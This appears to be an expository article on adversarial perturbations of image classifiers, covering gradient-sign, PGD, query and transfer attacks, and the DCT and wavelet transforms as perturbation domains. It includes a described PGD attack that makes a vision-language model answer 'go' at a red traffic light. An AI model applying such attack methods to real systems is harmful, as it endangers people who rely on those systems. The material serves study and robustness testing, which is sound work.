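# The discrete cosine and wavelet transforms of images as domains for adversarial perturbation

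## What are adversarial perturbations, and what does it mean to transform an image?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen so that a model gives a wrong output. For a neural network that recognises images, the change is typically a faint pattern of lighter and darker pixels. A person still sees a dog in the altered photograph, but the network labels it as something else. Most methods for making such patterns change the pixel values directly, but an image can also be represented in other ways. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), used in JPEG compression, represents an image as a sum of cosine waves of different strengths. The discrete wavelet transform (DWT) instead uses small localised patterns at several scales. Both transforms are reversible, so an attacker can alter the strengths of these waves or patterns, called coefficients, and convert the result back to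 pixels. Since the late 2010s, researchers have been testing whether this makes attacks easier to find or harder to stop.

### The attacker's problem

Image classifiers commonly take colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a photograph of this size consists of 150,528 numbers. Image files usually store each one as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers tend to divide by 255, so that every value lies between 0 and 1 and one brightness step is 1/255. A classifier is a function f that takes the whole list of values, x, and returns one score per class (1,000 scores for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs). Its answer is the class with the highest score.

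Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the search for a perturbation as an optimisation problem over such lists. Given an image x and a wrong label l, find the list of changes δ that

minimises ‖δ‖₂, subject to: f gives x + δ the label l, and every value of x + δ stays between 0 and 1.

They had no exact method for this, so they used an approximate one. It still found a hard-to-see perturbation for every network and every sample they tried. Random noise does far less damage. On MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, perturbations with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. With random noise of standard deviation 1, which made the digits hardly readable, the network still classified about half of them correctly.

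Later work mostly turns the problem round: fix the permitted size in advance and do as much harm as possible within it. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, give the usual form:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here y is the correct label, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier assigns less probability to y. The limit ε is called the budget. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong label, whereas in a targeted attack the attacker wants a particular one.

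The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of size. Two norms matter here. The L2 norm is the square root of the perturbation's energy, which is the sum of its squared values. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one value. The two norms can rank the same pair of perturbations in opposite orders. Raising a single value by 100 brightness steps makes both norms about 0.39. Raising all 150,528 values by one step each instead makes the L-infinity norm 0.004 and the L2 norm 1.52.

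Perturbation budgets are set by convention. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of classifiers by their resistance to attack, uses 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet. A budget of 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight brightness steps, about 3% of the range. A perturbation that uses all of that budget on a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 norm of 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget, so a result under one norm is weak evidence about the other.

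These limits are meant to ensure that the true label stays the same for any change within them, but they don't guarantee that a viewer won't notice the change. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, call such norms poor measures of perception. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that perturbations of 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because even simple detection algorithms spot nearly all the altered images.

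### Following the gradient

An attacker who has the network can calculate its gradient: for each of the 150,528 numbers, how fast the loss rises as that number rises. One backward pass through the network yields all of them together. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-line attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

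x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)).

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry in the gradient. The method then changes every pixel at once, making each one brighter or darker by ε, the full amount allowed, depending on which would raise the loss. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method was designed for speed. It does not search for the smallest perturbation that works.

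Goodfellow and colleagues used a simple model, a weighted sum of the inputs, to explain why such tiny changes matter. If there are n inputs and the weights have average size m, a perturbation of ±ε that matches the sign of every weight shifts the sum by εmn. The shift grows with the number of inputs, although no single input moves by more than ε. For example, if every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 8/255, the shift over 150,528 inputs is about 47. With random signs, most of the changes cancel and the typical shift is about 0.12, which is smaller by a factor of the square root of n, here 388. For a linear model, the gradient-sign step is the worst perturbation the L-infinity budget allows. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried it with ε at 0.25 on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

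Deep networks are only roughly linear, and only over short distances, so one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several short ones and looks at the gradient afresh each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard strong attack:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y))).

The step size is α. The projection Π brings the result back inside the budget whenever a step has left it. Under an L-infinity limit, this means clipping each value to within ε of the original. Under an L2 limit, it means shrinking the whole perturbation to length ε. For CIFAR-10, "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" used seven steps of 2 brightness units within a budget of 8, starting from a random point inside the budget. The paper also reports restarting the attack 100,000 times on each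 of several images. The final losses were close together, which led to the conjecture that no method relying on gradients alone would find perturbations with much higher loss.

In the 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues, with a budget of 16/255, the single step fooled ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on 49.2% of images, while ten small steps fooled it on 99.6%.

The method also works on models without a fixed list of classes. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* applies PGD to PaliGemma 2, a model that takes a picture and a question and replies in words. The picture showed a red traffic light, and the question was whether to stop or go. The loss compared the model's scores for the words "stop" and "go". After four steps "stop" still scored higher, 13.1 to 11.8, but by the eighth step "go" was ahead, 13.3 to 9.1.

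### What the attacker knows

All of this assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the model and can compute its gradients. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that this is a very strong assumption, useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case.

A query-based attack relies only on the model's outputs, which may include the class scores or only the final label, which is harder to exploit. With scores, the attacker can estimate a gradient by trial. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) explains that ZOO, one of the best-known query attacks, does this by finite differences, changing an input slightly and measuring how much the output changes. Changing one number at a time, a single gradient for a 224-by-224 color image would take 150,529 queries, one for the original and one for each change. Practical attacks use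 shortcuts to reduce this number. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) reports that query attacks on ImageNet typically took 10,000 to 100,000 queries, while a white-box attack could take as few as ten gradient computations. According to NIST, recent query attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a different network, the surrogate model, and then tries it on the target. This can work because networks share weaknesses. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that perturbations made for one network often fooled another, even one trained on separate data. But transfer attacks are much less reliable than attacks computed on the target itself. When Wang and colleagues tested perturbations computed on ResNet-50 on other networks, the ten-step version fooled VGG-16, another convolutional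 network, on 36.5% of images and ViT, a transformer with a quite different design, on 7.5%. The cruder single-step version fooled them more often, on 54.6% and 11.9% of images. Sharma and colleagues describe the problem as overfitting, meaning that the extra steps adapt the perturbation too closely to the surrogate.

### Stripes of different widths

Spatial frequency is the number of cycles a pattern completes over a given distance. In an image 224 pixels wide, one broad dark vertical stripe and one broad light one make a single cycle across the width. Alternating dark and light stripes, each one pixel wide, make 112 cycles, the most the pixel grid can represent. Stripes can also run horizontally, or a pattern can vary in both directions at once, as a chessboard does.

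Adding up enough soft-edged stripe patterns, each with the right strength, reproduces any photograph exactly. Broad stripes supply gradual changes, such as a sky that brightens towards the horizon or the overall shape of a face, while hair, sharp edges and camera grain require fine stripes. A perturbation is also a list of pixel values, so it can be built from stripes in the same way. A slow drift in brightness across the picture is a low-frequency perturbation, and speckle that changes from each pixel to the next is mostly high-frequency.

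### The same image in other coordinates

Going from pixels to stripes is a change of basis. Bobick, in *Frequency and Fourier Transform*, a set of computer vision lectures, treats an image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. The point's usual coordinates are the pixel values. Each value is the amount of a basic image in which one pixel is lit and the rest are black. A different set of basic images, such as the stripes, gives the same point different coordinates. Fleet and Jepson (2005), in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, describe the discrete Fourier transform, the best-known way to split a signal into waves, as a change of basis. The cosine and wavelet transforms use other basic images.

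Two pixels are enough to see it work. Let their values be a and b, and replace them with

s = (a + b)/√2 and d = (a − b)/√2.

The first coefficient, s, measures what the pixels have in common, which is the lowest frequency two pixels can have. The second, d, measures how they differ, the highest. Nothing is lost, because a = (s + d)/√2 and b = (s − d)/√2. The energy stays the same too:

s² + d² = (a² + 2ab + b²)/2 + (a² − 2ab + b²)/2 = a² + b².

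Two neighbouring pixels with brightness values of 100 and 104 have a total energy of 10,000 + 10,816 = 20,816. Their transform coefficients are about 144.2 and −2.8, with energies of 20,808 and 8, so the total is unchanged. Almost all of the energy is now in the first coefficient because the two brightness values are similar, as those of neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be.

An orthonormal transform is a reversible change of coordinates that preserves all lengths in this way. Its matrix T has the defining property TᵀT = I, which gives Parseval's identity: ‖Tx‖² = xᵀTᵀTx = xᵀx = ‖x‖². The factor √2 is needed because plain sums and differences would double the squared length. The transform is also linear, so T(x + δ) = Tx + Tδ, and an attacker can compute the coefficients of the perturbation separately from those of the image. Because the transform preserves length, an L2 budget sets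 the same limit on the perturbation whether it is measured in pixels or in coefficients.

The transform can change a perturbation's L-infinity norm, which is the size of its largest entry. Raising both pixels of a two-pixel image by 1 is a change of (1, 1), whose largest entry is 1, but its coefficients are (√2, 0), whose largest entry is about 1.41. Anyone who designs a perturbation in coefficients therefore has to convert it back to pixels to check that it stays within a limit such as 8/255.

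### Why the choice of coordinates matters

The new coordinates add no information, and for some purposes using them makes no difference. Guo and colleagues point out that random noise of a fixed L2 length, spread evenly over all directions in coefficient space, has the same distribution as such noise drawn in pixel space. This is because the transform only rotates or reflects the sphere of possible perturbations, which leaves the sphere unchanged.

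The choice of coordinates does matter for rules that treat each coordinate separately, such as the gradient-sign step. Suppose the gradient at the two pixels is (3, 1). Taking signs in pixel coordinates gives (1, 1), which brightens both pixels. In the new coordinates the gradient is (4/√2, 2/√2). Its signs are also (1, 1), but the step now adds one unit of s and one of d. Converted back to pixels, this step is (√2, 0), which brightens the first pixel and leaves the second unchanged. The two perturbations have equal energy, even though they change the pixels differently.

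The choice of coordinates also affects which restrictions are simple to state. The smooth change (1, 1) and the jagged change (1, −1) both have an L2 norm of √2 and an L-infinity norm of 1, so neither norm distinguishes them. In coefficients they are (√2, 0) and (0, √2), and the condition d = 0 allows the first but not the second. Excluding fine stripes from a perturbation of a full image would take a great many equations linking distant pixels, but in coefficients it takes only a frequency mask, which keeps chosen coefficients of the perturbation and sets the others to zero. One of the masks that Sharma and colleagues used keeps the lowest 128 of 299 frequencies in each direction, or about 18% of the coefficients.

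A mask also shrinks the search. Guo and colleagues got their best results by keeping about one eighth of the frequencies in each direction, which leaves 2,352 numbers to choose instead of 150,528. The naive gradient estimate, which nudges one number at a time, would then take 2,353 queries. This helps only if enough of the perturbations that fool the network are smooth.

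## What does the block DCT do to an image, and why do a few coefficients hold most of its energy?

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) turns a row of N pixel values into N coefficients, one for each cosine wave. Nasir Ahmed, T. Natarajan and K. R. Rao introduced it in a short paper in January 1974. In *How I Came Up With the Discrete Cosine Transform* (1991), Ahmed recalled that they submitted the paper as a correspondence item to publish it quickly, and had no idea how widely people would use the transform. The JPEG standard of 1992 made it part of everyday photography. JPEG cuts an image into squares, usually 8 by 8 pixels, and transforms each one separately. This is called the block DCT.

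The cosine transform comes in several types, and the usual one is type II. For pixel values s(0) to s(N − 1), its coefficients are

t(k) = αₖ Σₙ s(n) cos((2n + 1)kπ / 2N),

where n and k both run from 0 to N − 1. The factor α₀ is √(1/N), and every other αₖ is √(2/N). Wang and Mukherjee, in a 2023 history of the transform, point out that the original paper scaled the waves differently. The factors given here make the transform orthonormal. The inverse adds the waves up again:

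s(n) = Σₖ αₖ t(k) cos((2n + 1)kπ / 2N).

For N = 2, the first formula gives (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, the sum and difference from the two-pixel example. With more pixels, wave k completes k half-cycles along the row. Wave 0 is flat, wave 1 goes from light to dark once, and in a row of eight pixels, wave 7 changes sign from each pixel to the next.

### Eight pixels worked through

The brightness values in the row 52, 55, 61, 66, 70, 61, 64, 73 add up to 502, so the first coefficient is 502/√8, or about 177.5. This is the DC coefficient, which is proportional to the average brightness. The other seven are AC coefficients. The names come from electrical engineering, where DC stands for direct current and AC for alternating current.

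| k | Coefficient | Energy | Share of AC energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DC) | 177.5 | 31,500.5 | – |
| 1 | −14.4 | 208.2 | 59.2% |
| 2 | −5.7 | 32.0 | 9.1% |
| 3 | −6.7 | 45.4 | 12.9% |
| 4 | 7.1 | 50.0 | 14.2% |
| 5 | −3.1 | 9.5 | 2.7% |
| 6 | −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 7 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 1.7% |

The energies add up to 31,852, the sum of the squared pixel values. Coefficient 1 is negative because the row gets brighter from left to right, while wave 1 gets darker. The energy does not fall steadily with k. Coefficient 4 is larger than coefficients 2 and 3 because the row rises to 70, dips to 61 and rises again.

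If we set the last four coefficients to zero, the inverse transform gives, after rounding, 50, 56, 63, 66, 65, 65, 67, 70. The values still rise overall, but the bump at 70 is gone. The squared error before rounding is 65.8, which equals the energy of the four missing coefficients because the transform is orthonormal.

### Why the mean has to come out first

The DC coefficient holds 98.9% of this row's energy, mostly because brightness values are positive. Even a row that alternates between 52 and 73 at every pixel, which is about as jagged as a row can be, has 97.3% of its energy in the DC coefficient.

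Without the mean, the two rows differ sharply. The first has 351.5 units of energy left, and coefficients 1 to 3 hold about 81% of it. In the jagged row, those three coefficients hold under 8%, while coefficient 7 alone holds 82%. The share of an image's energy held by low frequencies therefore means little unless the mean is left out. *Beyond Compression* (2026), which studies how much information about frequency survives inside vision models, leaves it out by giving the energy in each of 12 frequency bands as a fraction of the non-DC total.

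Subtracting the average brightness of the whole image leaves the differences in brightness between blocks. These differences are image content, because the DC coefficients of all the blocks, arranged in the same positions as the blocks, form a small copy of the image. Subtracting each block's own average removes that copy as well and leaves only the variation inside the blocks.

### The 64 patterns of a block

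In two dimensions, the transform applies the same formula to every row of a block and then to every column of the result:

T(k, l) = αₖ αₗ Σₘ Σₙ S(m, n) cos((2m + 1)kπ / 2N) cos((2n + 1)lπ / 2N).

Here S(m, n) is the pixel in row m and column n, k counts half-cycles down the block, and l counts half-cycles across it. The inverse is again a sum of patterns, each weighted by its coefficient:

S(m, n) = Σₖ Σₗ αₖ αₗ T(k, l) cos((2m + 1)kπ / 2N) cos((2n + 1)lπ / 2N).

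An 8 by 8 block has 64 such patterns, usually drawn as an 8 by 8 chart. The top-left pattern is flat. The rest of the top row has vertical stripes that get finer towards the right, and the rest of the left column has horizontal stripes that get finer towards the bottom. Every other pattern is the product of a wave running across the block and a wave running down it, which looks like a soft checkerboard. The bottom-right pattern changes sign at every pixel in both directions.

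The DC coefficient of an 8 by 8 block is eight times the block's average brightness. The other 63 coefficients describe variation within the block. *DynaFilter* (2026), a system for filtering satellite images, measures texture by adding up the absolute values of those 63 coefficients. The total is large for edges and textured ground and small for plain background. *No Frames, Just Frequencies* (2026) collects statistics of each block coefficient over whole images and finds that brightening a picture raises the DC coefficient, while shot noise, the speckle in photographs taken in poor light, raises the high-frequency coefficients.

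For storage, JPEG lists the 64 coefficients by following a zigzag through the chart. The path starts at the DC coefficient, steps right to the coarsest vertical stripes, moves diagonally down to the coarsest horizontal ones, and continues back and forth along the diagonals to the bottom-right corner. All positions on one diagonal have the same k + l, so the list runs roughly from low frequency to high. The first ten entries are those with k + l of 3 or less. After JPEG rounds the coefficients, the list often ends in a long run of zeros, which takes up little space.

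### One block or the whole picture

The same formula can be applied once to a full 224 by 224 pixel image by setting N = 224. Like the block DCT, this gives 50,176 coefficients per colour channel, as many as there are pixels. But "low frequency" means slow variation within a block in the block DCT, and slow variation across the whole image in the full-image DCT.

The lowest AC wave in a block completes half a cycle in 8 pixels and would complete 14 cycles if continued across the picture. In the whole-image DCT, that wave has index 28. Indices 1 to 27 stand for slower waves, which no single block can represent. A gradual change from a light sky to a dark field therefore appears in the block DCT mainly as a difference between the DC coefficients of different blocks.

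Attack papers often use the whole-image DCT. In *RobPI*, Xue, Zheng and Lou (2026) transform each colour channel as a whole and treat the top-left corner of the coefficient array as the low frequencies. Guo et al. and Sharma et al. also apply their frequency masks to the whole image. The block DCT is the natural choice where JPEG is involved, because JPEG rounds its coefficients.

A whole-image DCT mask that keeps the lowest 28 of 224 frequencies in each direction leaves 784 coefficients per channel. The image also has 784 blocks, so an attacker who changes only the block DC coefficients has the same number of values to choose and could also claim to be working at low frequency. The whole-image mask produces smooth blotches, but changing the block DC coefficients produces a mosaic of flat squares, and the sharp steps at their borders need high frequencies. If the brightness of each square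 is random and independent of its neighbours, about 38% of the mosaic's energy lies outside the lowest 28 by 28 coefficients of the whole-image DCT.

Changing one block coefficient affects only 64 pixels, while changing one whole-image coefficient adds a faint wave across the entire picture. In *Compression, Restoration, Resampling, "Compressive Sensing"*, Yaroslavsky (2014) considers the block version better for compression. The spectrum of a full image mixes the spectra of everything in it. A small object therefore contributes little to any one coefficient of the full image, but it stands out in the spectrum of its own block.

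### Correlated neighbours

The transform weights all waves equally, so the low-frequency coefficients must be large because of the images themselves.

Let a and b be two neighbouring pixels, measured as departures from the average brightness, with the same variance σ² and a correlation ρ, which is usually high in photographs. The sum and difference coefficients of the two-pixel example, s and d, then have

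variance of s = (1 + ρ)σ², variance of d = (1 − ρ)σ², covariance of s and d = 0.

The variances of s and d add up to 2σ², the same total as for the two pixels, but s holds a fraction (1 + ρ)/2 of it. That fraction is 97.5% at ρ = 0.95 and falls to half at ρ = 0, where the transform doesn't concentrate the variance at all. If neighbouring pixels were negatively correlated, d would hold the larger share. Because the covariance of s and d is zero, neither gives any linear information about the other, so a program can discard d without damaging s.

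For longer rows, the Karhunen–Loève transform (KLT) does the same job. It starts from the covariance matrix, which lists how strongly each pixel varies with every other, and uses the matrix's eigenvectors as its basic patterns. The coefficients are uncorrelated, and each one's variance is the matching eigenvalue. If we keep the same K coefficients for every row, no other orthonormal transform can retain more variance on average. Statisticians call this method principal component analysis (PCA). Its drawback is that the patterns depend on the data, and Wang and Mukherjee add that there is no fast algorithm for computing the transform.

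The DCT began as a substitute for it. Strang explains that Ahmed, Natarajan and Rao were looking for approximate eigenvectors of a particular covariance matrix, in which two pixels i and j have correlation ρ raised to the power |i − j|. The cosines do not depend on ρ at all, and the reason shows up in the inverse matrix. Apart from a constant factor, the inverse has 1 + ρ² along the main diagonal, except for a 1 at each end, and −ρ on either side of it. Everything else is zero. As ρ approaches 1, its rows become

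1, −1 at the top; −1, 2, −1 in between; −1, 1 at the bottom.

Strang shows that the eigenvectors of this limiting matrix are the type-II cosines, with eigenvalues 2 − 2cos(kπ/N). A matrix and its inverse have the same eigenvectors, so the cosines are the limit of the KLT patterns. The eigenvalues of the inverse grow with k, so the variances shrink with k and the slowest waves hold the most energy. For eight pixels and ρ = 0.95, the DC coefficient holds 88% of the variance and coefficient 1 holds another 7%. The DC coefficient has variance because average brightness differs from row to row.

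This model ignores the edges and textures in photographs. Wang and Mukherjee therefore compared the transforms on the Kodak collection, a standard set of test photographs. They computed the KLT from all 8 by 8 blocks in the set, kept the K coefficients with the largest variance under each transform, and measured the error for each K. The DCT's error was almost as low as the KLT's, and lower than that of the Fourier transform or the Hadamard transform, which uses square waves.

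Ahlawat (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Transform Coding Using DCT, Hadamard, and PCA*, found the DCT best or nearly best with 8 by 8 blocks, but PCA was ahead from 16 by 16 upwards and far ahead at 32 by 32. The 8 by 8 result does not contradict the optimality of the KLT, because the KLT is optimal only when the choice of coefficients is fixed in advance, and Ahlawat kept the largest coefficients of each individual block. PCA's lead at 32 by 32 is probably inflated, since Ahlawat fitted PCA to the same image used to test it. A 512 by 512 image, for example, has only 256 blocks of that size, so 256 fitted patterns, a quarter of the full set, are enough to reproduce every block perfectly.

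Yaroslavsky gives a more visual reason for the success of the cosines, based on how the transform handles the edges of the image. The Fourier transform treats a row as if it repeated forever. In the worked row, the final 73 would be followed by the initial 52, and representing that jump requires high frequencies. The DCT in effect appends a mirror image of the row before repeating it, so 73 is followed by 73 and there is no jump.

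### The falling spectrum of photographs

The correlation model describes short rows, but for whole images researchers usually look at the power spectrum, the average energy per coefficient at each frequency f. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) explains the link between the two. If image statistics are the same everywhere in the picture, then for large images the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix approach plain waves. This makes waves the right patterns but doesn't determine which of them carry the energy. Measurements of photographs show that power falls as frequency rises, roughly as 1/f^β with β near 2.

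If the exponent is exactly 2, doubling the frequency cuts the energy per coefficient to a quarter. But each band spanning a doubling of frequency has four times as many coefficients as the band below it. Every such band therefore holds the same total energy, and the picture has the same statistics when enlarged or reduced. Ruderman and Bialek found this kind of scale invariance in photographs taken in the woods (*Statistics of Natural Images*, 1993).

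Other measurements give somewhat steeper slopes. *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024) gives a typical exponent of about 2.4 for natural scenes, and *The Shape of Events* (2026) measured 2.46 for ImageNet. According to *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012), the exponent varies slightly from image to image, with small differences between land and underwater scenes and between natural and built ones. Mammograms typically have larger exponents.

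These small differences in the exponent matter for compaction. If the power law held exactly over a 224 by 224 whole-image DCT, the lowest 28 by 28 coefficients, 1.6% of the total, would hold about 70% of the non-DC energy with an exponent of 2 and about 91% with an exponent of 2.46.

The remaining coefficients are small but not zero. *How Many Directions Must a Truncated Diffusion Sampler Retain?* (2026) computed the KLT variances of small colour patches, including 8 by 8 and 16 by 16 pixels. Average brightness had one of the largest variances, and the rest fell off as a power law, which fitted much better than an exponential. Every direction had some variance. At the finest scales the variances dropped faster than the power law, which the paper attributes to lens blur, in-camera processing and JPEG compression. Some of the compaction in a photograph therefore comes from the equipment rather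 than the scene.

### Measured shares, and images that compact badly

On one test photograph, Yaroslavsky found 95% of the variance in 7.4% of the whole-image DCT coefficients. With blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, the average was 7.1%, so dividing the image into blocks made little difference. The same share of the variance required 8.1% of the coefficients with the Haar transform (the simplest wavelet), 9.6% with the Fourier transform and 14% with the Walsh–Hadamard transform. These percentages are for the strongest coefficients, wherever they lie. A low-frequency corner of the same size, which is what a frequency mask keeps, can't hold more of the variance and usually holds less.

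In *GigaBench*, Fusconi, Costanzino and colleagues (2026) removed the mean from ten images of about a billion pixels each and measured the share of the remaining energy above a quarter of the highest frequency the pixel grid can represent. Only about 5% of coefficients lie below that limit. The share above it was 8.5% in a panorama of Venice and 9.1% in an aerial photograph of Munich, so the lowest-frequency 5% of coefficients held more than 90% of the energy in both. Two scans of polished marble had 0.7% above the limit, and a microscope slide of kidney tissue had 0.3%, partly because the scanner's optics had blurred the finest detail. Ten images can't represent photographs in general, and ordinary pictures have far fewer pixels.

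Even when a block contains a sharp edge, a few coefficients hold most of its energy. In an example from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the four coefficients in the top-left corner hold 83.1% of such a block's energy, and the top-left sixteen hold 92.4%. Both groups include the DC coefficient, which could inflate their shares, but it makes little difference here. For an ideal vertical edge down the middle of a block, with the mean removed, the shares are 82% and 92%.

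Fine, dense detail compacts less well. In the *GigaBench* set, the weakest case was a Hubble image of the Andromeda galaxy, a dense field of tiny stars, with 26.8% of its energy above the limit. Small print is also hard to compact. A pen stroke one pixel wide puts a single dark pixel into a row of eight. Averaged over the eight places where that pixel can fall, each DCT coefficient gets exactly one eighth of the energy, so there is no compaction. Recordings from event cameras, which register changes in brightness instead of brightness itself, lie in between. *The Shape of Events* measured an exponent of 1.48 for an event-camera version of ImageNet.

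Random noise is the extreme case, because its pixels are uncorrelated and a transform can't concentrate its energy in a few coefficients. The lowest 1.6% of coefficients hold 1.6% of the energy on average. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) plots the spectrum of Gaussian noise beside that of a photograph, and the noise spectrum is flat. When added to a photograph, such noise is much weaker than the image at low frequencies but can be stronger than the image at the highest frequencies.

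## What does a multi-level wavelet transform do, and what does its approximation band hold?

The discrete wavelet transform (DWT) separates an image into a smaller, smoother copy and the details missing from that copy. It can split the copy in the same way, and each further round yields details at a coarser scale. Mallat's *A Theory for Multiresolution Signal Decomposition* (1989) showed how to do all of this with one pair of short filters. JPEG 2000, a later compression standard from the group behind JPEG, applies the DWT to the full image instead of the DCT to blocks.

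### Two filters and every second sample

A filter slides along a row of pixels and computes a weighted sum at each position. A low-pass filter averages neighbouring pixels, which keeps slow changes in brightness, while a high-pass filter takes their differences, which keeps fast changes. The Haar wavelet uses the simplest pair of filters, with low-pass weights 1/√2 and 1/√2 and high-pass weights 1/√2 and −1/√2. These give the same s and d as in the two-pixel example.

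For the row of pixels 52, 55, 61, 66, 70, 61, 64, 73, the low-pass filter gives the sums 107, 116, 127, 136, 131, 125 and 137, each divided by √2. Neighbouring sums share a pixel, so the transform keeps only every second one: 107, 127, 131 and 137. It also keeps every second output of the high-pass filter, which leaves the differences −3, −5, 9 and −9, again divided by √2. The eight pixels become eight coefficients, from which every pixel can be recovered exactly. For the first pair, (107 − 3)/2 = 52 and (107 + 3)/2 = 55.

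The four approximation coefficients, which come from the sums, hold 31,754 of the row's 31,852 units of energy. Most of that energy comes from the row's mean. Excluding the mean, the approximation coefficients hold 253.5 of the remaining 351.5 units, or 72%, compared with 81% for the first four DCT coefficients of the same row. If we set the differences to zero and invert the transform, both pixels in each pair take the pair's average, and the row becomes 53.5, 53.5, 63.5, 63.5, 65.5, 65.5, 68.5, 68.5.

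The next level treats the four approximation coefficients as a new row and splits them again.

| Level | Approximation coefficients | Detail coefficients | Energy of the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7, 89.8, 92.6, 96.9 | −2.1, −3.5, 6.4, −6.4 | 98 |
| 2 | 117, 134 | −10, −3 | 109 |
| 3 | 177.5 | −12.0 | 144.5 |

After three levels, one approximation coefficient and seven details remain. The approximation coefficient, 177.5, equals the DC coefficient of the row's DCT.

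### Rows, then columns

For an image, the transform filters every row and keeps every second column, then filters every column and keeps every second row. A 224 by 224 channel first becomes two arrays of 224 rows and 112 columns, then four arrays of 112 by 112. Rabbani and Joshi (2002), in an overview of JPEG 2000, note that filtering the columns first would give the same coefficients because the filters are linear.

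The approximation band, LL, is low-pass in both directions. The other three are detail bands. For a square of four pixels with a and b above c and d, the Haar coefficients are

LL = (a + b + c + d)/2
HL = (a − b + c − d)/2
LH = (a + b − c − d)/2
HH = (a − b − c + d)/2.

These names follow JPEG 2000, where the first letter stands for the horizontal filter. *JPEG 2000 Part I Final Committee Draft Version 1.0* (ISO/IEC, 2000) defines HL as high-pass horizontally and low-pass vertically, so HL coefficients are large at vertical edges, where brightness changes from left to right. *WaveTransform* (Anshumaan, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020), an attack that perturbs chosen bands, assigns LH to the horizontal direction and HL to the vertical one.

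Spelling the names out doesn't remove the ambiguity, because "horizontal detail" can mean either brightness changing horizontally or a horizontal edge, across which brightness changes vertically. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for the band that is low-pass along rows and high-pass along columns, which is LH in JPEG 2000. To compare results for LH or HL across papers, a reader needs to know in which direction each paper applied the high-pass filter.

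Mallat illustrated the bands with a white square on a black background. The square's horizontal edges appeared in one detail band, its vertical edges in another, and its corners in HH. In natural images, detail coefficients were large around edges and in textured areas, but most were close to zero. Mallat examined seven images at four levels and modelled the histograms with a curve proportional to exp(−(|u|/α)^β), where u is the coefficient. In a typical example, β was 1.14. A Gaussian has β = 2, so the fitted curve has a sharper peak at zero and longer tails.

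### Splitting the approximation again

At each further level, the standard transform splits only LL. The three detail bands stay as they are.

| Level | Size of LL | Coefficients in LL | Share of all coefficients | Detail coefficients added | Variance in LL, simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 by 112 | 12,544 | 1/4 | 37,632 | 95% |
| 2 | 56 by 56 | 3,136 | 1/16 | 9,408 | 88% |
| 3 | 28 by 28 | 784 | 1/64 | 2,352 | 77% |

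The values in the last column come from applying the Haar wavelet to the correlation model behind the DCT, extended to two dimensions with a correlation of 0.95 between neighbours in each direction. Values for real photographs will differ, but each level still shrinks LL to a quarter of its previous size and moves some of its energy into the detail bands.

Three levels produce ten bands, which together hold as many values as the original channel (784 + 2,352 + 9,408 + 37,632 = 50,176). A colour image has 3 × 784 = 2,352 approximation coefficients at level 3, the same number that the whole-image DCT mask of Guo and colleagues leaves free. Because 224 is 32 × 7, the channel's sides can be halved evenly five times, which leaves a 7 by 7 LL band. CIFAR-10 images are smaller, and their LL band is only 4 by 4 at level 3.

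LL still looks like a picture. In *Trans-defense*, Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues (2025) built a network that removes adversarial perturbations and treats LL as a standalone half-size image before splitting it again. The values need rescaling for display because each Haar level doubles them. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a uniform image of brightness c has a first LL equal to 2c everywhere, and its details are all zero. Their method flags regions with unusually large detail coefficients and doubles its threshold at each level to allow for this growth.

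### Why the level-3 Haar LL equals the block DC coefficients

At level 1, each Haar LL coefficient is the sum of a 2 by 2 square of pixels divided by 2. The next level adds four neighbouring coefficients and divides by 2 again, which gives the sum of a 4 by 4 square divided by 4. At level 3, the result for an 8 by 8 square S is

LL₃ = (1/2)³ Σₘ Σₙ S(m, n) = (1/8) Σₘ Σₙ S(m, n).

In the block DCT, setting k = l = 0 makes every cosine equal to 1. The DC coefficient is then

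T(0, 0) = α₀ α₀ Σₘ Σₙ S(m, n) = (1/√8)(1/√8) Σₘ Σₙ S(m, n) = (1/8) Σₘ Σₙ S(m, n).

Both grids start in the top-left corner and use the same squares, 28 in each direction, so the two sets of 784 numbers are identical. More generally, the Haar LL band at level J equals the DC coefficients of a DCT with blocks of 2^J by 2^J pixels.

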